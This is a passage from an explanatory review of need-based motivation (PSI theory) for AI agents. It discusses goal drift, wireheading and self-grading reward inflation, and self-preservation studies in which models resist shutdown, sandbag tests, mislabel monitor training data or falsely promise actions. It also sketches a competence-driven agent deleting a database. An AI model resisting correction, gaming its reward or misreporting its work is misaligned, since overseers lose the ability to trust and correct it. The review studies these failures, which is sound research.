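2. *Need estimation:* it measures its deficits and calculates its urges.
3. *Modulation:* the needs and urges set six modulators, including arousal and focus.
4. *Feeling:* it labels the resulting state, for example as "concern".
5. *Appraisal:* it interprets the situation in the light of that state.
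6. *Candidate generation:* it lists possible actions.
7. *Scoring and selection:* it chooses one of them.
8. *Execution:* it carries out the action.
9. *Evaluation:* it compares the outcome with what it expected and learns from the difference.
10. *Governor:* it moves its motivational state part of the way towards a new one.

The actions are general types, such as empathising, asking a clarifying question or staying silent. The agent chooses a type before it writes the reply, so a developer could trace the reply back to the deficits that led to it. This is much harder when a language model goes straight from the user's message to an answer.

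Mikeda and Goertzel work through two examples by hand. In one, a student starts a meditation session in distress, which raises the agent's nurturing, affinity and competence deficits. The agent responds with empathy and then guides a breathing exercise. In the other, a user asks a research assistant to summarise the literature on sleep and memory. The request is so broad that the agent's need to reduce uncertainty outweighs its other needs, and it asks what the user wants to know before it searches.

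Neither example is an experiment. Mikeda and Goertzel report no test results and say they are not presenting a complete implemented system. The project notice *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to code for MetaMo, the mathematical framework behind the governor, but gives no results either.

The formulas also need some repair before anyone can program them. For example, the urge formula is

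urge = importance × φ(target − *n*)

where φ is a function that can make large gaps count much more than small ones. Mikeda and Goertzel define *n* as the need's deficit, but then a larger deficit would produce a weaker urge. The formula works only if *n* is the present level.

### Fast and slow choices

To choose an action, the agent combines two sets of preferences. A fast path favours whatever serves the most pressing need, much like Dörner's engine. A slow path scores every action against all the agent's goals, which is closer to Tyrrell's most successful scheme. The agent blends them:

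preference = *λ* × fast preference + (1 − *λ*) × slow preference

*λ* lies between 0 and 1. It rises with urgency and arousal, and falls when the situation needs careful thought, such as when a request is ambiguous.

Suppose the fast path rates empathising at 0.7 and a breathing exercise at 0.3, while the slow path rates them at 0.4 and 0.6. With a *λ* of 0.3, the exercise wins by 0.51 to 0.49. With a *λ* of 0.4, empathising wins by 0.52 to 0.48. The preferences change gradually with *λ*, but the choice switches at a single point, where *λ* is one third.

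At the end of the turn, the governor smooths the change in the agent's state:

new state = (1 − *α*) × old state + *α* × proposed state

The step size *α* depends on two "overgoals" from MetaMo. *Individuation*, the pull towards safety and a stable identity, makes the steps smaller, while *transcendence*, the pull towards exploration and growth, makes them larger. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes a balance between these two drives as part of any open-endedly intelligent system.

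The formula for the step size is

*α* = *α*₀ × (1 − individuation) + *β*₀ × transcendence

An agent with an individuation of 0.8 and a transcendence of 0.2 has a step size of 0.12 if *α*₀ is 0.4 and *β*₀ is 0.2 (both invented values). It needs about 18 turns to cover 90% of the distance to a new state. If the two overgoals swap values, the step size is 0.48 and the agent needs about four turns. Mikeda and Goertzel don't specify which variables the governor smooths. If they include the need levels, a cautious agent could still be underestimating a user's distress many turns after the user mentioned it.

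### What the MetaMo condition guarantees

MetaMo also sets a condition that is meant to keep the agent stable. If *F* is the update that turns one motivational state into the next, and *d* is the distance between two states, the condition is

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*) + *ε*, with *c* below 1

Imagine two copies of an agent in different states, *x* and *y*, that receive the same message. After the update, the distance between them can be at most *c* times the old distance plus a small allowance, *ε*. With a *c* of 0.8 and an *ε* of 0.05, a distance of 1 shrinks to at most 0.85 after one turn, 0.73 after two and 0.33 after ten. In the long run, the limit is

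*ε* / (1 − *c*) = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25

According to Mikeda and Goertzel, the condition prevents small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour within a few cycles. But it limits only the distance between states, and two copies that start 0.01 apart may still end up 0.25 apart. Their behaviour can still differ widely, because a tiny change in the state can change which action is chosen.

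An agent can even satisfy the condition while dithering. Suppose its state is a single number, its urge to reduce uncertainty. It asks a question if the number is above 0.5 and otherwise gives an answer. Asking sets the number to 0.475 and answering sets it to 0.525, so the agent alternates between asking and answering. The condition still holds because any two states lead to next states at most 0.05 apart, which is within the allowance.

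A selection threshold could prevent this. Mikeda and Goertzel include one among their modulators, using MicroPsi's name for it, "focus", but it doesn't appear in their formulas for scoring or blending.

The governor's smoothing does not ensure that an agent meets the condition either. Suppose two copies differ by 0.1 in competence, and low competence leads to still lower competence, so that their proposed states differ by 0.15. With a step size of 0.2, the new difference is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.11. If the difference keeps growing by 10% a turn, it will eventually pass about 0.17, the most the condition allows. Smoothing slows this growth but does not stop it. A developer would have to prove that the agent's actual formulas meet the condition, and Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not yet fully connected the condition to their scoring rule.

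### An objection that removes only one term

The scoring rule has a separate weakness. For each goal, the slow path combines the considerations in favour of an action with the objections to it, and then adds up the results:

score = sum over goals of weight × (geometric mean of considerations) × (1 − objection 1) × (1 − objection 2) …

The geometric mean keeps a strong consideration from hiding a weak one. Two considerations scored 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. Mikeda and Goertzel intend the objections to work almost like vetoes, especially those based on legitimacy or safety. In the formula as printed, however, an objection affects only the goal it belongs to, so the other goals can still outweigh legitimacy.

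In this invented example, a user asks for an acquaintance's home address. The agent can give the address or offer to pass on a message. Both goals have a weight of 1.

| | Give the address | Pass on a message |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Legitimacy | 0 (full objection) | 0.4 |
| Score as printed | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score if the objection applies to the whole sum | 0 | 0.8 |

The problem gets worse with more goals, and the meditation agent has eight. If they all have a weight of 1, an action that scores 0.6 on every goal totals 4.8. An action with a full legitimacy objection scores 0 on that goal, but if it scores 0.7 on each of the other seven, it totals 4.9 and is chosen instead.

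A developer could enter the legitimacy objection under every goal, or multiply the whole sum by (1 − objection). The two fixes give the same result, since multiplying every term by a number multiplies the sum by that number. The developer would then have to decide which objections should reduce an option's whole score. If aesthetic objections did so too, the agent could withhold urgent advice because it was awkwardly worded. The agent would also need a default, such as declining to act, for cases where every option scores zero.

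The repaired rule still depends on how strongly the agent rates the objection. Suppose giving the address would score 0.9 on each goal without the objection, and the agent rates the objection at only 0.5. The total is then 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the agent still gives out the address.

### D2A: needs that a language model reads

D2A ("Desire-driven Autonomous Agent") is a working system that its developers presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) lists it among several recent language-model agents that use psychological theories of needs or values to choose actions.

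In D2A, a character called Alice lives in a text-only house with four rooms. She has 11 needs, including food, sleep, cleanliness, safety, company and joy. Each need has a level from 0 to 10 and a set point that depends on Alice's personality. For example, the set point for company is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if she is slightly sociable. At every step, each level may drop by 1, with a probability that also depends on her personality.

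The program stores these numbers, and a language model handles most of the other steps. It turns each level into a description, so that a food level of 2 becomes "nearly starved", and proposes three activities. It then predicts how each would affect Alice's needs and picks the one that seems best. Afterwards it estimates the new levels, for example raising food from 2 to 8 after a meal. The agent therefore has PSI's leaking tanks, but not its formula for urges or its selection threshold.

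The developers compared D2A with three other agents, all based on Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o judged which of two activity sequences seemed more human, and it preferred D2A's in 85% of comparisons with ReAct, 72% with LLMob and 66% with BabyAGI. The developers also added up the deficits that remained after each step. Over eight steps from random starting levels, D2A reduced its deficits much more than the others did. Over 12 steps from equal starting levels, its advantage was not significant, and sequences written by people reduced the deficits most.

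These results show that a language model can use descriptions of needs to choose sensible activities. They don't show that needs are better than other kinds of goal, because the comparison agents were never given the need levels they would have had to correct. The longest runs lasted only 42 steps. The measure also ignored any excess above a set point, so it could not have detected an agent that kept eating after it was full.

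The developers also tested D2A with a component that planned several hours ahead. D2A then responded slightly less well to its current needs, possibly because it kept to the plan after those needs had changed. This looks like a mild form of lock-in, though the developers reported no measure of variation for these longer runs.

Other researchers have also focused on how believable such agents are. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), three evaluators rated eight simulated townspeople from 0 to 5. A version with an added affection component scored 4.36 for emotional naturalness, versus 3.65 for the basic version. A believable agent may still neglect a need or pursue it too far.

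### One need is easy, two are not

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested directly whether language models can keep needs near their set points. At each step, the model read the rules, the current levels and the full history of its actions and rewards. It then answered with the amount it wanted to consume:

new level = old level + amount consumed + random change

With a single need, the random change was a whole number between −5 and 3, so the level fell by 1 per step on average. The model earned one point per unit consumed. If the level was more than ten units from its set point, the model also lost ten points for every unit of that distance.

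Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times for 100 steps with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024. With one need, both models largely succeeded. With two independent needs, both sometimes drove one of them far above its set point. The table shows part of one run by GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Amount consumed for need B | Need A, distance from set point | Need B, distance from set point |
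|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 12 | 5 | +3 | +33 |
| 35 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 97 | 315 | +6 | +10,342 |
| 100 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

At step 97, the model earned 315 points for consuming and lost about 103,000 for exceeding the set point. It could see both figures, and it regulated need A almost perfectly in the same run. In another run, GPT-4o mini handled both needs well until about step 40, but need B then climbed to more than 200 above its set point, a failure that a shorter test would have missed.

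Both models also neglected goals in a task with diminishing returns, where they had to divide up to ten units per step between two growing totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku eventually gave every unit to total A, which reached 1,076 while total B stayed at 154. The last ten units earned about 0.9 points in A but would have earned about 6.3 in B. An explicit hint to balance the two totals improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

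Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, none of which they tested. One is *self-imitation*, in which a model continues the pattern of its earlier actions instead of responding to the current situation. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini fell into a repeating cycle of harvesting two, three and four units, although by the end it could have taken five at every step without reducing the stock. The task had only one resource, so this cycle was not alternation between needs, though an observer might mistake it for that.

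Pihlakas and Kuriakose published only selected runs and gave no overall failure rates, so their tests show that these failures happen but not how often. Larger or newer models may do better.

### Goal drift in agents without explicit needs

Researchers have run similar tests on more recent models, using ordinary goals. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away over time from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal.

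Arike and colleagues measured drift by how much less of its budget an agent invested in line with its goal with such pressure than without it. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agents to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift significantly.

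In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investments after the switch back in any of 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. This resembles lock-in, but no strong motive keeps the agent on its old goal.

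The agent may drift because it copies its own earlier behavior. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced only the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests the same kind of self-imitation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

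Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the portfolio test with newer models, ten times per setting. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps of pressure. They did less well when they had to act against an existing record of behaviour:

| Test | Reliably followed the current goal | Often failed to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | all the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
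| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, to varying degrees, the other models |
| Researchers replace the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

In the last test, the models that failed kept pursuing their earlier goal even though the system prompt no longer contained it. An agent with stored needs would use a changed set point in its next calculation.

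Values from training can also override the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks each and a rule to follow. In one setting, the rule was to save time by not rechecking users' login credentials, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which favoured security, when the comments argued for speed.

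In PSI terms, GPT-5 mini behaved as if it had a heavily weighted need for security that nobody had put in the prompt. This isn't clearly a fault, since a human programmer might also listen to a colleague's security warning. But preferences differed between models. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments argued that full user data was more useful. A developer who reads only the prompt therefore can't predict which instructions an agent will give up under pressure.

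### Does a described need work like a stored one?

A stored need controls behaviour through its level, its urge and the selection rule. A language model can take over any part of this chain:

| Agent | What updates the level | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Dörner's engine | sensors | a formula |
| Mikeda and Goertzel's design | an estimate based on the conversation | a formula |
| D2A | a language model | a language model |
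| Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests | the simulation | a language model |

Mikeda and Goertzel criticise D2A because its desires come from text prompts and not from persistent deficits. This criticism is only partly fair, since D2A does carry each need's level over from one step to the next. The more important difference is that nothing forces the language model to act on those levels.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulation displayed exact levels at every step, but the models sometimes went on consuming when they were thousands of units above the set point. A simple program that consumes exactly the amount missing could never overshoot in this way. For these two models, then, a need in the prompt could influence the choice but did not control it as an urge does in a PSI agent. The newer models' resistance to drift suggests that prompts have become more reliable, though Menon and colleagues tested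 single goals, not several needs that the agent had to balance.

A fixed selection rule would not remove all of the language model's influence. In a design like Mikeda and Goertzel's, a language model may still help propose actions and write the replies. If the model underrates an objection or carries out "ask a clarifying question" manipulatively, the rule will work correctly on misleading information. Mikeda and Goertzel recognise that a system could learn to fake compliance while pursuing something else, and they want developers to keep its states and actions open to inspection.

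None of these experiments compares a described need with a stored one under the same conditions. Researchers could do so by building two agents with the same language model, needs and tasks. In one, the model would read its need levels and choose an action. In the other, a program would multiply urge by expected success, apply a selection threshold and tell the model which action to carry out. They could then change one deficit halfway through a long run and measure how many steps each agent took to respond, how often it switched goals, and how far each need strayed from its set point.

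## Which parts of the human model fail to carry over to an AI?

PSI theory assumes that an agent has one body, that its needs change slowly and that it can satisfy them only by acting on the world. A program can run in several copies, work much faster than a person and edit its own memory, so the same formulas can produce different behaviour, sometimes safer and sometimes more dangerous.

### Who sets the needs?

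People inherited their needs rather than choosing them. Natural selection gave animals motivations that move them to survive, reproduce and learn, according to *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020). Animals that got hungry too late starved, so their hunger settings died out. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds that a living body's set points are not arbitrary, because the body stops working if it strays too far from them. A failing body also gets worse at looking after itself.

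A designer has to choose the agent's numerical settings. Volkmer and Alsabah drew each agent's leak rates at random from a bell curve. They chose the curve's average and spread by trial and error, along with how often food should appear. These settings depend on each other. In their simulation, a successful food trip makes up for about 40 steps of leakage, so if a trip takes 25 steps, the agent has about 15 left for everything else. If the designer doubles the leak rate, a 25-step trip makes up for only about 20 steps of leakage, so the agent starves.

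A designer would soon notice a mistake that killed the agent, but a wrong leak rate for competence or certainty doesn't. Volkmer and Alsabah describe an agent with a large leak in its competence tank as "the adventurous type", which looks for challenges for their own sake. A supervisor could easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen leak rate for a personality. Similarly, a conversational agent with an empty affiliation tank runs as well as one with a full tank, unless a programmer adds a penalty. Its need for company reflects only how the designer thinks it should behave.

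### One body

A person can't walk to a pond and pick sunflowers at the same time, so PSI has a selector that chooses one intention to act on at a time. An AI can run several copies of itself and give each need its own copy. The needs then compete for computing power instead of control of a single body.

An AI that can run one copy of itself for each need avoids much of the switching problem. In the two-need model, each deficit grew by 0.005 per step, and the agent could reduce one of them by 0.05 per step. If a copy's speed is proportional to its share of the computing power, 10% is enough to keep one need steady and 20% is enough for both. The copies don't have to travel between needs, so the agent can't waste time going back and forth and doesn't need a selection threshold.

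Copies of an AI agent can interfere with each other. One copy may finish a task by spending money that another is saving for an emergency. PSI has no rule for such conflicts because its selector picks only one intention to carry out at a time.

The designer also has to decide which tanks the copies share. In Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation, a failed trip to a known food area lowers an agent's competence by 0.3. If four copies shared a competence tank and all failed at once, they would empty it before any success could refill it. With separate tanks, the copies would soon rank their needs differently, so a developer could not infer one copy's priorities from another's.

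### Time

Hunger builds up over hours, and getting up to eat takes effort, so people rarely switch between needs from one second to the next. A program can compare its motives at every step and switch with almost no effort. This is harmless if switching has no drawbacks, because the agent can then always serve its larger deficit. But switching does have drawbacks in software that a designer may overlook, such as leaving a file half edited or having to reread notes when the agent returns to a task.

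Comparing motives more often also makes a mistaken switch more likely. Suppose each comparison has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. An agent that compares its motives once a minute has about a 6% chance of at least one mistaken switch in an hour. If it compares them once a second, the chance is about 97%.

The designer must also decide how long a time step lasts. With a leak of 0.005 per step, a full tank lasts 200 steps, which is 3 hours and 20 minutes at one step per minute but only 3 minutes and 20 seconds at one step per second. On fast hardware, a conversational agent could run out of affiliation while the user is typing. The designer could tie the leak to the clock instead, but then an agent switched off overnight would start the day with every tank empty. PSI theory doesn't address this problem because it models people, who can't be sped up or paused.

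### Satisfying a need or changing its reading

In people, hunger fades after eating fills the stomach. In a program, how well a need is met is a number in memory, and an agent with access to that memory could raise the number directly. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

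*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents the problem as a function *d* between the true reward and the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward = *d*(true reward)

The agent's actions can change the function *d*. In a PSI agent, a similar function connects the real level of a need to its reading. If the engine has three litres of water but has set its gauge to always read ten, its deficit reads zero, and it won't look for water even as its boiler runs dry.

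PSI's selection rule would favour such tampering. In the earlier example with Volkmer and Alsabah's rule, a meal had an *m′* of 0.30 and a conversation 0.375. The agent's four weighted deficits add up to 1.35, so a plan that resets all four readings has an *m′* of 1.35. That plan also always works, which raises its motive strength further.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested tampering by reinforcement learning agents in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the other had a similar task. The agents earned rewards for completing the task and for reducing three deficits, which they could do by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had an action that set all three deficits to zero.

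Without this action, agents learned the first task in 71 of 80 training runs and the second in 20 of 20. With it, they learned the first task in only two of 80 runs and never learned the second.

An agent could gain at most 0.75 from satisfying its needs in one episode, because the drive was the sum of the squared deficits and each of the three deficits started at 0.5 (3 × 0.5² = 0.75). An agent that reset its needs got this reward immediately. As the deficits grew again, it lost as much reward as it would regain at the next reset. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent could always earn more than 0.75 by completing the task. The best strategy was to reset the needs once or twice and also complete the task.

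The agents failed to learn this strategy, and their choices stayed close to random, possibly because the resets removed the guidance that the needs were supposed to give. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions resets its needs about every seventh step. At the slower of the two growth rates in these tests, each deficit then reaches only about 0.04, and picking up the key earns 0.002 instead of 0.25. The lost guidance can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs did better. With one set of training settings, they learned the first task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents that could reset their needs.

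Penalizing resets helped the agents learn the task. They learned it in every run with a penalty of 0.1 per reset, but in only three of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01.

Language models can also inflate a reward that they control. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models on three tasks, using each model's own grade as its reward. When one of them summarised news articles, its grades rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, quality was about 0.20. When the models graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when it did.

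Africa and Ting also proved that tampering is always the better choice if it is always available and earns the maximum reward at every step, while honest work earns less. Metoyer's reward doesn't meet these conditions, because a second reset earns almost nothing until the deficits have grown again.

Their experiment is relevant to designs like D2A, where a language model estimates how far an activity has satisfied each need. Training such a model to keep its needs satisfied would also reward it for estimates that are too high.

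A separate sensor can protect the water reading, since the water exists outside the program. Certainty is harder to protect because an agent can raise its certainty without changing its memory. Dörner and colleagues mention a mild form of flight in which someone stops looking at the parts of reality that have proved unpredictable. A software agent could do the same by not reading its error logs.

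### Self-preservation as a built-in need

Dörner and colleagues write that the engine's striving at first only keeps it able to strive. It moves around to find the water and fuel it needs to keep moving. Its needs for water, fuel and an undamaged body therefore have much the same effect as a need to survive.

The usual concern about self-preservation in AI does not depend on a built-in need. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which capable agents with very different final goals tend to adopt some of the same intermediate aims because those aims are useful for many goals. For example, an engine that has no needs and only collects nucleotides would still have a reason to keep running, because it can't collect any after it stops.

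A job gives the engine a reason to keep running only until the job is finished or its owner cancels it, whereas the need for fuel continues either way. However, a developer can read the fuel need, and can lower its weight or stop the tank from draining before a shutdown. The developer has no such gauge for an aim that the agent has worked out for itself.

Whether a PSI agent would resist shutdown depends on how it expects shutdown to affect its tanks. If the developer freezes the tank levels, no deficit grows while the agent is off. But if the agent's competence tank drains whenever someone interrupts a task, the agent has a motive to keep running.

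### Self-preservation in current models

Language models can protect themselves without PSI's tanks. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from six developers to make decisions about their own future. In one scenario, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report a fault in its own dose checks, which will get it deactivated or restricted. Zhang and colleagues counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome as self-preservation, even if the agent only protested and then complied.

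This happened in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases, the step the user needed never happened. This was often not visible in the conversation, because in 35% of the cases the agent promised to take the step and then did not.

The agents cited their own fate in 37% of the cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. A stated reason may not be the real one, so Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed mainly in what was at stake for the agent:

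| Behaviour | Agent is affected | Agent is not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels deceptive transcripts when helping to train a monitor | 21% | 7% |
| Fails a knowledge test on purpose | 24% | 5% |
| Resists a cost cut | 51% | 64% |

The mislabelling and the failed tests suggest that some agents respond to threats to themselves. The cost cut suggests a different motive, since the agents defended an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Other people's interests could also have a large effect. When a user told a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

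These results don't show that the models have a drive to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) had a small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios, and warns that a preference for "KEEP" does not demonstrate a motive or intention. Some of Zhang and colleagues' cases may reflect caution. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but handed the decision back to the human in 43% of its cases.

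Developers can also train a model to behave this way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single replies that treated their continued operation as worth preserving. Researchers then tested the models in longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one, a model argued clearly for its own preservation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A self-preserving attitude can therefore carry over from short training examples to situations the examples did not cover.

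In Zhang and colleagues' tests, self-preservation blocked the necessary step in 24% of episodes when the agents faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced a restricted mode. The share of episodes in which the agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. By analogy, saving a PSI agent's memory and need levels before shutdown might remove the agent's built-in reason to resist, but not a reason that comes from its job.

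### Competence as a drive for control

PSI treats control over one's surroundings as an end, whereas the standard account treats it as a means because it is useful for many goals. Volkmer and Alsabah count control and power as parts of competence, and Dörner and colleagues write that the needs for competence and certainty ultimately increase the engine's control over its environment. An agent with a low competence tank therefore has a motive to gain control even when it has no task to use it for.

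Someone who needs to feel effective can wreck a telephone box, but a person's limited reach limits the damage. A software agent with administrator rights might delete a company's database with a single command. If any effect fills the competence tank, the agent's program would register the deletion as a success.

The rewards for different actions determine how tempting the harmful ones are. In Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation, where some agents attacked others to gain competence, an agent whose competence leaks by 0.005 per step can maintain it with one successful attack every 70 steps, one exploration every 50 or one exchange of information every ten. A designer could make attacks less tempting by increasing the reward for harmless actions, or by giving no competence for effects that nobody asked for.

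Current language models may already tend to keep control. Zhang and colleagues studied nine types of decision and found the most self-preservation in decisions about giving up access or computing power. It occurred in 69% of those episodes, and all 15 models showed it. Decisions about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle. The cause is unclear, because the models have no competence tank and access is useful for almost any task. But a need for competence could strengthen this tendency.

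### The safety case for bounded needs

An important argument for PSI's drives is that the agent can satisfy them and stop. Suppose one engine earns a point for every litre of water it holds, while another loses points equal to the squared distance from a set point of ten litres. Going from nine to ten litres raises both scores by one point. Going from ten to eleven raises the first engine's score by another point but lowers the second's by one. Only the first engine has a reason to keep taking water without limit.

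Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that too much of a regulated quantity harms the goal the agent was pursuing. They associate set points with final goals, and diminishing returns with means that have no natural upper limit.

PSI agents aren't always fully protected against excess. Under Volkmer and Alsabah's rule, an agent stops looking for more when a tank is above its set point, but it has no motive to bring the level back down or to avoid overfilling a tank as a side effect of other actions.

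The argument fails completely if a need can never be fully met. Suppose a correct prediction adds 0.01 to the certainty tank and a wrong one removes 0.05. Even without a leak, the agent must predict five out of six events correctly to keep the tank steady. If its world is too random for it to predict more than 80% of events, however much it learns, the tank loses at least 0.002 per event on average. The agent then has a permanent motive to explore, collect data and acquire more sensors, much like an agent that maximises information.

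Foresight can also turn a limited need into an open-ended project. Dörner's engine responds to present urges, so it doesn't seek water from the pond when its tank is full. An agent that minimises all its future deficits has a reason to dam the stream and then guard the dam, because each step makes a future shortage slightly less likely. A penalty for effort would limit this, unless the agent could start a copy of itself that lacked the penalty and have the copy do the work. The agent's other needs might still hold it back, but only if the dam harmed something they measure.

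Copying an agent creates another problem because the copies' needs add up. If each of a thousand copies has a set point of ten litres, together they need 10,000 litres.

An agent may not behave as its limits imply. Metoyer's agents failed at their task even though their needs could earn them only a small, fixed reward. The small 2024 language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested could wait and do nothing when a single need was too high, but not reliably when they had two.

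### Does an AI need motivation of its own?

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that machines need internal drives to work well, because today's systems can carry out actions but don't adjust them properly to the situation. He points to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but, when hungry, becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food. The worm probably has nothing like a human feeling of motivation, so Suri concludes that a machine could be motivated without one too.

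*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes tying an agent's reward to the state of its internal variables. These would include uncertainty, which could change the agent's goals or how fast it learns. This is close to Dörner's certainty tank.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that general intelligence should be understood in terms of living agents, and that people can't expect complete alignment or near-total control of powerful general agents, even in principle. The most they could expect is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

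Agents without such needs are already useful, which weakens the case for adding them. Zhang and colleagues note that organisations use AI agents to schedule work, update customer records and edit files. Such agents can take their goals from instructions. They sometimes drift from those goals, but no experiment has shown that stored needs would prevent this.

Suri's argument is more convincing for robots. A robot's battery runs down and its joints wear out, so needs for energy and repair would measure things it depends on. The hungry worm is a good model for a robot that should try harder to reach its charger as its battery empties, but it isn't a reason to add a need for affiliation or competence to an agent that answers email.
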